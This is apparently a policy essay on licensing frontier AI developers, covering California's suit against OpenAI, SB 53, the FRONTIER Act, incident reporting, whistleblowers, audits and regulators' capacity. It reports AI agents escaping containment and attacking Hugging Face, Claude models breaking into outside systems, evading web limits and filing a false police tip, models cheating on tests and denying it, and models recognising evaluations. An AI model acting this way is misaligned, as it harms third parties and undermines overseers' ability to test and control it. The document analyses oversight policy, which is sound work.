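On September 14, the day Forlini's article appeared, OpenAI's Altman called for federal rules and for government help in negotiating an international treaty to slow AI development, including in China, though he had opposed mandatory government approval the year before. A comprehensive federal bill had OpenAI's and Anthropic's support but had not passed by mid-November, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*.

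Altman may have sincerely wanted regulation, since a lab racing its competitors can want a rule that it would not follow alone. But calling for regulation requires very little of a company, and OpenAI could have published its loss-of-control ratings without waiting for Congress.

In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. At the end of the month he subpoenaed OpenAI for information (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November.

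The title page of the complaint cites two older state laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, but not SB 53. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) describes the first as a ban on unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. Since "unlawful" can include breaches of other statutes, the state could in principle use a violation of SB 53 to support its case. But the state's main argument, which does not depend on such a violation, is that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, and misled the public about its safeguards.

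One of the state's allegations, that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", closely resembles a breach of SB 53. To prove a breach of that law, the state would have to show that those policies were part of the published framework. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it can argue that OpenAI deceived customers by not acting as it had assured them it would, whichever document the assurances came from.

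The older laws also offer stronger remedies. Bonta wants civil penalties, a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, and the surrender of any profits from the practices he calls risky. Surrendering profits, unlike paying a fine, directly reduces what a company gains from such practices. But the amount would be hard to calculate, because OpenAI was not selling the experimental models and a court cannot easily value the research time that weak containment saved.

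A court order would be more like a licence condition, since OpenAI would have to obey it in its later work. But it would come only after the harm and a lawsuit, a judge rather than a specialist agency would supervise it, and it would bind only one of the competing labs.

OpenAI stressed this last point in its reply. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had since the attack published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions.

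Other developers seem to have had similar failures. On 12 November, four days before the state sued, a group of nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges, citing press reports, that several of these companies have been investigating first dozens and eventually thousands of events in which models acted without human control. Like the state's claims, these are accusations rather than findings.

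If the failures are that common, part of California's explanation is doubtful, though this does not excuse OpenAI. The state blames an internal culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, but pressure to compete on speed would produce the same conduct at several firms with quite different cultures. An order against OpenAI alone would then not reduce the pressure on its rivals, and might leave OpenAI slower than they are.

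The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has cooperated. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general. The state says OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI did tell Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, repeats the state's complaint that OpenAI withheld details of the full set of incidents.

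A licensing agency would be in a stronger position in such a dispute. Bonta has to persuade a judge before he can force OpenAI to change anything, and the company can keep training and selling models while the case continues. An agency could require full answers as a condition of the licence and refuse to approve the next model until it received them. Delay would then hurt the firm instead of the regulator, and considerably so when the firm is racing competitors.

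### New York, Illinois and the European Union

SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi. Like California's law, they rely on safety frameworks, disclosure and incident reports. New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The escalation is sensible, but the amounts are too small to affect a decision worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

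The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models. Those with the most capable models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Developers still write much of the detail, but they must satisfy the regulator, the European Commission, that the result meets the Act's requirements.

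The EU's sanctions are much heavier than California's. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which is effectively a stop order. For a firm with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $150 million, which would not outweigh the $500 million shortcut even if detection were certain. For a firm with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.2 billion, and a 50% chance of paying it would outweigh the shortcut.

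These powers were only four months old in December 2026, so any case against a frontier developer would still be at an early stage. The European rules have nevertheless influenced OpenAI's May framework, which serves both California and the EU but makes some promises only for the EU. OpenAI promises to draw up and carry out a corrective plan if it finds that it has departed from the European code, but makes no such promise for California. It also promises to update its report on a model covered by the EU Act if new evidence seriously undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

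The differences suggest that OpenAI reads each law closely and writes what it requires. This is encouraging for supporters of licensing, since OpenAI seems to write a more demanding document when the law is more demanding. The differences do not show that OpenAI's engineers work differently on models it will sell in Europe.

### Changes in conduct and changes on paper

SB 53's clearest effects so far are on documents. OpenAI has a new framework, a procedure for amending it and a commitment to review it every year. Its lawyers oversee the updates, which makes sense because the text can lead to fines, but their involvement may also favour cautious wording. On outside testing, for instance, OpenAI writes only that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts".

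There is much less evidence that the law changed how OpenAI tests or releases models. After the February accusation, the company had good reason to make sure that its next system cards matched its framework. But it wrote a new framework in May and released three models without the ratings that the new framework describes. Managers worried about a penalty could have added a table of ratings with little effort, or deleted the tiers from the text. Most likely, they either believed they were complying or did not think the fine was worth much attention.

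After July, OpenAI strengthened its containment and twice paused some of its work. Embarrassment, fear of new laws and the danger of another escape explain these changes better than a $1 million fine does. The first pause began in August, before California announced its investigation, and SB 53 did not clearly apply to the attack that had exposed the problem.

This record is poor evidence against licensing, because SB 53 lacks most of the features that are supposed to make licensing a deterrent. The penalty is tiny, the firm writes and amends its own conditions, and the law doesn't cover much internal testing. A firm that isn't deterred by a $1 million fine might behave very differently if a violation could block its next launch. The record is better evidence that a licensing agency would face disputes over what its conditions mean. OpenAI disputed the meaning of its framework's wording but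 never claimed it was free to ignore the framework, and in February it raised the dispute while customers were already using the model.

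## How a regulator would learn that corners were cut

OpenAI says it learned of the July attack on Hugging Face from the victim. OpenAI then told the public. A shortened safety test has no victim to report it, so a licensing agency would need other ways to find out. The less likely the agency was to find out, the larger its penalties would have to be to deter firms.

The agency would have five main sources of information, and the firm could interfere with all of them.

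| Channel | What reaches the regulator | Who can block it | What candour costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | The firm's account of an accident or loss of control | Managers who do not look, or who decide that the event falls outside the definition | Sanctions, lawsuits and bad press |
| Near-miss reports | Failures that happened to do no harm | The same managers, more easily because nobody else may know | Embarrassment, and evidence for a later case |
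| Staff | Internal decisions, such as a manager overruling a tester | The firm, through contracts, dismissals or the fear of them | Often more for the employee than for the firm |
| Inspections | Logs, security settings and test records | Lawyers who dispute access, or legislators who fund too few inspectors | Staff time and some risk to trade secrets |
| Outside auditors | A professional opinion of the firm's practices | The firm, if it chooses, pays and briefs the auditor | Fees, and a written record of its faults |

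### What a firm has to report

*Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), enacted in California, gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. But few events qualify. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury.

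The July text of the FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition for both. It also gives the developer only 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it has enough information to reasonably believe one has occurred. According to Targeted News Service, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Her revisions widen the reporting duty further.

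| Event | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text | Trahan's November revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | Mostly not reportable | Reportable if it involves stolen weights or a loss of control | Reportable |
| Model deceives its developer | Reportable if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Same as SB 53 | Reportable |
| Incident the firm missed but should have known about | Not reportable until the firm discovers it | Not reportable until the firm learns the relevant facts | Reportable |

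The last row matters most for deterrence, because if the deadline starts only when a firm discovers an incident, a firm that never searches its logs never has to report anything. Under a "should have known" rule, California could argue that OpenAI's deadline began with the signs of escaped agents that the company allegedly missed or ignored before the attack on Hugging Face. The parties would then have to argue about how carefully a competent developer searches, which would serve the public better than arguing about whether the firm happened to look.

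A separate House bill, described in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), would require reports within seven days and have the Commerce Department consult developers about what must be reported. Officials need that technical advice, but the firms giving it would benefit from a high reporting threshold.

Near misses are valuable because catastrophes are too rare to learn from. In American aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports of them since 1976, removing details that would identify the pilots. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, even if the aviation regulator hears of it some other way. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The regulator gives up some penalties to get information it might not otherwise receive.

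Anonymity would be much harder to provide for AI labs than for pilots, because there are so few large developers. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and from January 2027 it requires the state to publish an anonymised summary every year, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. Informed readers may still be able to guess which firm had which incident. The regulator could still protect firms from penalties, which is probably a more important part of the aviation bargain than anonymity.

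### What Anthropic found when it looked

Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 illustrate how much a regulator would depend on a firm's own search for incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models were taking security tests meant to run offline, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

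Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' actions. That search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. The company noticed the gap in August, while assembling records to share with METR, the outside evaluator, and then found a fourth case from January. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review, and the company found nothing else as serious.

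The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, even though Anthropic had already searched for such cases. Anthropic found the gap because it expected to show its records to an outsider, which suggests that audits can improve self-reporting before the auditor has read anything. The volume of flagged transcripts also suggests that a near-miss rule requiring companies to report everything that looked odd could overwhelm a small agency.

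On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covered less serious conduct. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said that the effects were minimal and that it had briefed the White House and notified every agency involved.

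In an incident that became national news, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders on 18 July, posing as someone who might know about the case. The model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

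SB 53 almost certainly did not require Anthropic to report the tip to the state, because nobody was injured. Haiku is also the smallest of Anthropic's model lines, so it may fall below the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. The disclosure is therefore good evidence that a leading developer will sometimes report more than the law requires, but weaker evidence of what the same company would do if each report could endanger its licence. The disclosure also brought Anthropic several days of embarrassing headlines, which a rival that never searched its own logs would have avoided.

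Outside testers sometimes see the conduct for themselves. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) examines tests of Claude Mythos 5 by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute published its own report on 4 August, eleven weeks before Anthropic's assessment. Anthropic could not have kept those nine runs secret. But the institute had deliberately left the internet connection on, so government testers can cause incidents as well as detect them.

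### When silence is cheaper than confession

Suppose a firm discovers that its staff have broken a licence condition. The penalty is $1 billion, and the regulator has a 10% chance of finding out if the firm says nothing. The firm would pay $100 million on average if it stayed silent, and the full $1 billion if it confessed. Raising the penalty to $10 billion gives the firm more reason to stay silent, because doing so would then save it $9 billion on average instead of $900 million.

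The law can fix this by adding a penalty for concealment or by reducing the penalty for firms that confess. The table shows how large either change must be when the ordinary penalty is $1 billion.

| Chance of discovery if the firm is silent | Extra penalty for concealment must exceed | Or the penalty after confession must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1 billion | $500 million |
| 10% | $9 billion | $100 million |
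| 5% | $19 billion | $50 million |

If a hidden breach will probably go undiscovered, the penalty for hiding it must be heavier than the penalty for the breach itself to give a firm reason to confess. A licensing agency may be unable to impose a penalty that heavy. Suppose a firm's licence is worth $50 billion and confessing a breach carries a 20% chance of revocation, for an expected loss of $10 billion. If the firm stays silent and has a 10% chance of being caught, its expected loss is only $5 billion, even if the agency always revokes the licence when it discovers a hidden breach. The firm would confess only if it thought confessing carried less than a 10% chance of revocation.

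The July text of the FRONTIER Act increases the potential penalty for concealment over time. The maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a firm that withheld a report for a year could owe $365 million. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected penalty would be only $36.5 million.

Leniency for firms that confess need not weaken deterrence. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that a regulator can charge offenders who confess slightly less than they would expect to pay by staying silent. The expected cost of breaking the rule hardly changes, and the regulator saves the expense of catching them. But leniency cannot create deterrence where there was none. With a 10% chance of discovery, a firm could take the $500 million shortcut from the earlier example, confess, pay just under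 $100 million and keep the rest.

A sensible regulator would therefore offer aviation-style leniency for reporting accidents and honest mistakes, but not for deliberate breaches. It would also need a good chance of discovering problems itself, because managers have a stronger reason to confess when they are more likely to be caught. Inspectors, auditors and protected employees can all raise that likelihood.

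### Staff who speak out

Employees can report what a log would not show, such as a manager's reason for ending a test early. SB 53 forbids a developer to punish a covered employee for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, and an employee who wins a case can recover legal fees.

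The main weakness of California's whistleblower protections is the definition of a covered employee, which includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who noticed a skipped test would probably not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

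The Great American AI Act, a U.S. House draft released in June 2026, included whistleblower protections taken from an earlier bipartisan bill, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* considers them the draft's best provision because they covered the whole industry, did not expire and could not be signed away. The July FRONTIER Act, which replaced that draft, left them out.

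Under the July bill, any member of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, by the advocacy group ARI, therefore overstates the problem when it objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. But the bill would not protect an employee who made such a report from being fired, and many breaches, such as a shortened test, are not incidents. The bill would also displace some state law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53 as a target but describes the displaced subjects as transparency, audits and incident reporting, so the state's whistleblower rules might survive.

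A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard such cases are to judge from outside the company. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

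The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A lab has to protect secrets that would help thieves or competitors, and a researcher can mishandle them while raising a legitimate concern. But colleagues deciding whether to speak to an outside evaluator will notice that three people lost their jobs, whoever was right. That could reduce what METR hears from OpenAI's staff, even if the company didn't intend it.

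SB 53 may offer little help in a case like this, because it protects disclosures to public authorities and to certain people within the firm, and METR is neither. A licence could close the gap by giving staff the right to speak freely to any approved evaluator, under the regulator's rules for handling secrets. The firm could still punish someone who leaked model weights, but it could not decide on its own what staff could tell evaluators.

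Many lab employees also have a financial reason to stay silent, because they own shares that would fall in value if the firm lost its licence. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) offsets such incentives by paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. At the top rate, SB 53's maximum fine would produce a reward of $300,000, which is unlikely to persuade a well-paid researcher to risk a career. Revoking a licence would raise no money, so a licensing agency would need a separate fund for rewards.

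### Inspections

The best evidence on inspections comes from ordinary workplaces. California's safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces in hazardous industries to inspect, so *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) could treat the regulator's records as an experiment. It compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

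Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales, credit ratings or firm survival. This counts against the claim that enforcement must damage competitiveness, although a manufacturer that fits a guard to a machine loses much less time than a lab that repeats a month of tests.

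The study measured what happens after an inspector visits, but not how far the threat of a visit deters everyone, because the comparison group faced the same threat. Under licensing, that general threat matters at least as much as the visits themselves. An effect of 9.4% would also be disappointing for a catastrophic risk, and nobody could confirm a similar effect among five or six labs whose worst accidents may never have happened before.

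There are so few frontier AI firms that a regulator could inspect all of them all the time, whereas an agency that oversees thousands of factories has to choose a sample. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. An inspector with permanent access to a lab's records could see when a test started and stopped, whether a test environment had an internet connection, and who approved an exception.

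For breaches of that kind, the chance of detection might rise well above 50%. It would remain low if the firm made the decision in conversation or never planned a test in the first place. Inspectors who spend years at one company may grow sympathetic to it, so the agency would have to rotate them. They might also be unable to interpret the more technical records.

### Publicising violations

An inspection can also influence firms that the inspector never visits. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces that had committed serious violations, generally when the penalty reached a cutoff of around $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) compared workplaces near offenders just above the cutoff with workplaces near offenders just below it. The two groups of offenders had committed almost equally serious violations,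 but generally only those above the cutoff were named in a press release.

After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The evidence suggests employers were mainly worried about how their workers would respond.

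That explanation fits AI labs fairly well, since they compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety and could easily move to a rival. But the effect is unlikely to be as large. Without a press release, local employers might never have heard about a violation, whereas every frontier lab already follows its rivals' scandals in the national news. Also, after a watchdog publicly accused OpenAI of an earlier breach, the company released three models without the ratings described in its framework.

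An official finding might still have more effect than a watchdog's accusation, because the company could less easily dismiss it as a misreading. But publicity also discourages companies from reporting their own breaches. A regulator could therefore publicise the breaches its inspectors uncover and keep companies' prompt, honest reports confidential, unless the public needs the information to protect itself.

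### Auditors paid by the firms they audit

Illinois's frontier AI law requires outside audits, but California's and New York's do not, according to DLA Piper. The July FRONTIER Act would require them nationally. Large developers would have to hire a third party every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. The very largest would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a government-licensed body that would judge whether the framework was good enough and report at least every six months.

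Pollution control has shown the danger of this arrangement. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 plants, run with the state's regulator. Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but independent measurements found that 59% did. The false readings tended to fall just below the legal limit.

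For about half of the plants, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives by assigning auditors at random, paying them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sending a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Because the researchers combined several changes, the experiment does not clearly show which mattered most.

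The July bill contains only some of these protections. The U.S. House of Representatives text bars a developer from making an annual auditor's pay depend on the result, and either from having a financial interest in the other. A verification organisation sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot edit it first. The organisation also has a strong reason to be honest, because the government must revoke its licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

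But the developer would still choose its auditor, as Gujarat's plants did. It could also restrict note-taking and copying during the annual audit and make the auditor work on its premises. The bill is unclear about how much of the annual report officials would see. One provision gives them a redacted version, but another requires the developer to send the government an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

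The conflict of interest could be worse in AI than in Gujarat. An auditor who lost one plant in Gujarat could find another, but an AI auditor with five possible clients would lose a fifth of its market by offending one. Random assignment would also achieve less if only two or three organisations had the necessary expertise, since each would soon know every lab's managers. But with so few firms, it would be easy to pay auditors from a common fund.

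AI audits would be harder to repeat than pollution audits. A second team of pollution inspectors can measure the smoke from the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Government testers could rerun a sample of a lab's safety tests only if the lab had kept the exact version of the model that the auditor examined. A licence would therefore need to require developers to preserve those versions and the test records.

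## Whether regulators can judge a safety claim

Even if a licensing agency obtains every record of a lab's safety tests, its staff still have to interpret them. An inspector can confirm from the logs that a four-week test lasted four weeks, but it takes a specialist to tell whether the lab ran the test competently. Even specialists may not currently be able to tell whether the result shows that the model is safe enough to release.

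| Task | What the agency would examine | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that a test took place | Start and end times, the version of the model, who signed off | A trained inspector |
| Judge whether the lab ran it well | How hard the testers tried, whether the equipment worked, whether the model cheated | Someone who has run such tests |
| Decide whether the model is safe | All the test results, and how the model is likely to behave and be used after release | Possibly nobody, with much confidence |

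A completed test may need an expert to interpret it, because an inspector with a checklist would record that the test took place but could miss that the model cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. AISI treats its counts as minimums because its monitor may have missed some cases. In one test, which AISI had mistakenly made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

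A regulator's lack of expertise weakens deterrence, because a firm has little to fear from a breach that the regulator notices but cannot prove. Suppose the regulator notices half of all badly run tests but can prove its case in only a fifth of those, so that the chance of detection and proof falls from 50% to 10%. In the earlier example of a $500 million shortcut, the firm would then comply only if it expected revocation in at least 10% of proven cases, instead of 2%.

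### The argument that licensing asks too much

A crash test is useful because engineers know roughly how cars crash. General-purpose AI models have no typical use to test in the same way. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), written by lawyers and computer scientists mostly at Stanford, makes this a central objection to licensing, because officials would have to write a standard for a product before anyone knew what customers would do with it.

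Developers also update their models often, and an update can change a model's behaviour or make it easier to attack. The agency would have to decide which updates required a new application. If it included minor updates, it would have more applications than it could handle and would delay repairs, but if it included only major ones, a firm could obtain a licence for one model and sell something quite different.

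By August 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 950 medical devices that use AI, which suggests that a government agency can learn to judge AI products. But each device has a defined medical purpose. The FDA has begun to let manufacturers agree some future updates with it in advance, though these cannot change the type of patient or the setting. Almost every new customer, by contrast, uses a general-purpose model in a new setting.

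The FDA's pace would also be too slow for frontier AI. Guha and colleagues cite a median drug review time of 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications had fallen to 10.1 months, but the agency may have become faster partly by accepting less evidence. In 2026 OpenAI went from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6.2 Astra in about nine months.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) add in *An FDA for AI?* that frontier AI involves deep uncertainty, in which nobody can put reliable odds on the outcomes. An AI lab cannot run a trial to measure the risk of catastrophe, whereas a drug company can give a pill to several thousand people and count the side effects.

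Even an alarming test result can be hard to interpret. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots about pandemics and got the names of four dangerous germs and advice on obtaining them. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar information on Wikipedia. Their comparison is weak evidence about the far more capable models of 2026, but a regulator would still need a similar one to know how much danger a model adds.

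The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, arguing that harm often depends on how somebody uses a model, which no test of the model alone can reveal. A marketing department and a criminal collecting passwords may both ask for a persuasive email, and the model writes much the same email for both. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust estimates of catastrophic risk. Insurers can count past car accidents, but AI has no comparable record, so forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

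Narayanan and Kapoor would put the effort into resilience, meaning defences that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as email filters, better hospital security, and checks on orders for biological materials. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an earlier essay on their site, relies mostly on a different argument, that cheaper training will let unlicensed developers ignore the law. That may be true, but it is a poor reason to expect OpenAI or Google to ignore the law.

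The argument about context is strong for misuse by customers but much weaker for accidents inside a lab. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before any customer had used the experimental models, so a regulator would not have needed to predict customers' behaviour to see that the containment was inadequate.

Resilience also requires a capable government. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US federal government is not known for handling the necessary legislation, funding and coordination well. A government that cannot recruit enough people to examine five labs may also struggle to protect thousands of hospitals. Kapoor and Narayanan have few objections to voluntary government tests before release, which could give defenders time to prepare. A fixed waiting period would also give defenders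 time, and officials could enforce it without deciding whether the model was safe.

*AI as Normal Technology* also predicts that a badly misaligned system will fail in less critical jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. Companies normally adopt machinery in this order, but the early jobs will reveal misalignment only if the system behaves in them as it will later.

### Models that recognise tests

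In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested could pass every test and still be dangerous.

Anthropic looked for internal signs that the model regarded a situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. It found them in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The 96% figure does not show how often the model changed its behaviour, but this measure comes closer. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse,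 or by how much, which a regulator would need to know.

Evaluators cannot rely on a model to disclose that it suspects it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that when the UK institute tested the older Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

Passing a safety test can be much weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can recognise the test. Suppose an agency believes that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A safe model always passes the test, and a dangerous one passes 10% of the time if it does not recognise the test. A pass then lowers the estimated chance of danger from 10% to about 1%. But if a dangerous model recognises the test 80% of the time, and always behaves well when it does, it will pass 82% of the time. A pass then lowers the estimate only to about 8%. The second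 case is pessimistic because real models do not always behave well when they suspect a test.

In July, Claude Mythos 5 took actions against real people during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such conduct as important evidence even if the model claims to believe that nothing is real.

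A regulator may therefore learn more from a failed test than from a passed one. It could be fairly confident in refusing a licence to a model that attacked people in a test, but much less confident in approving one that did not.

Experts with access to the same incident can still disagree. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the replays, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute differ over whether the reason was improved training or greater awareness of being tested. The newer models are safer if training explains the improvement, but they may only be harder to test if the reason was greater awareness.

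Hiring more experts would not remove this problem, because the developers have it too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. It also reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Requiring proof of safety for a licence would therefore amount, at present, to banning the most capable models. Some campaigners would welcome that, but if a legislature wants a ban, it should choose one openly.

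Better access to models would help somewhat. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators may soon be unable to verify rigorous claims about loss of control without "white-box" access, meaning the ability to examine and alter a model's internal workings. A licence could require labs to grant this access, which evaluators otherwise get only if the lab agrees.

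### What government evaluators have to work with

The American body that assesses new models has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government recently renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has stopped publishing its research.

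CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since.

Congress has considered giving the centre more money. *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June that would authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient. He proposed amendments to raise the amount to $100 million and remove the cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers.

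A rough estimate of the workload suggests why he was worried. Five labs that each released a model every two months would produce 30 models a year. If a team needed four weeks for each model, the centre would need three teams. Thirty people at a full cost of $350,000 each would cost $10.5 million, more than the centre's present budget, even before computing power. But the problem looks solvable, because even $100 million a year is small beside the billions that a single frontier lab spends.

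Britain has more experience. UK AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By 2025 the institute had about 100 technical staff and advertised salaries of up to roughly £145,000 for the most senior. That is generous for the civil service, but a leading lab can offer several times as much, usually with shares. The institute can attract people who want to work in the public interest, though it may struggle to keep them.

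The European Commission has the strongest legal position. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents and access to a model to evaluate it, and can fine a company that refuses. The British institute depends on the companies' cooperation, and the American centre largely does too. The Commission's powers are of little use, however, without staff who know what to look for in a model. Its AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them worked on other tasks, such as promoting AI in European industry.

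The US government has some expertise and resources that the labs lack. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, lists its classified intelligence, its knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and its secure computers. She adds that agencies have no usable arrangements for applying these resources to a model, and that the government lacks the developers' methods and talent.

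### How the FAA came to rely on Boeing

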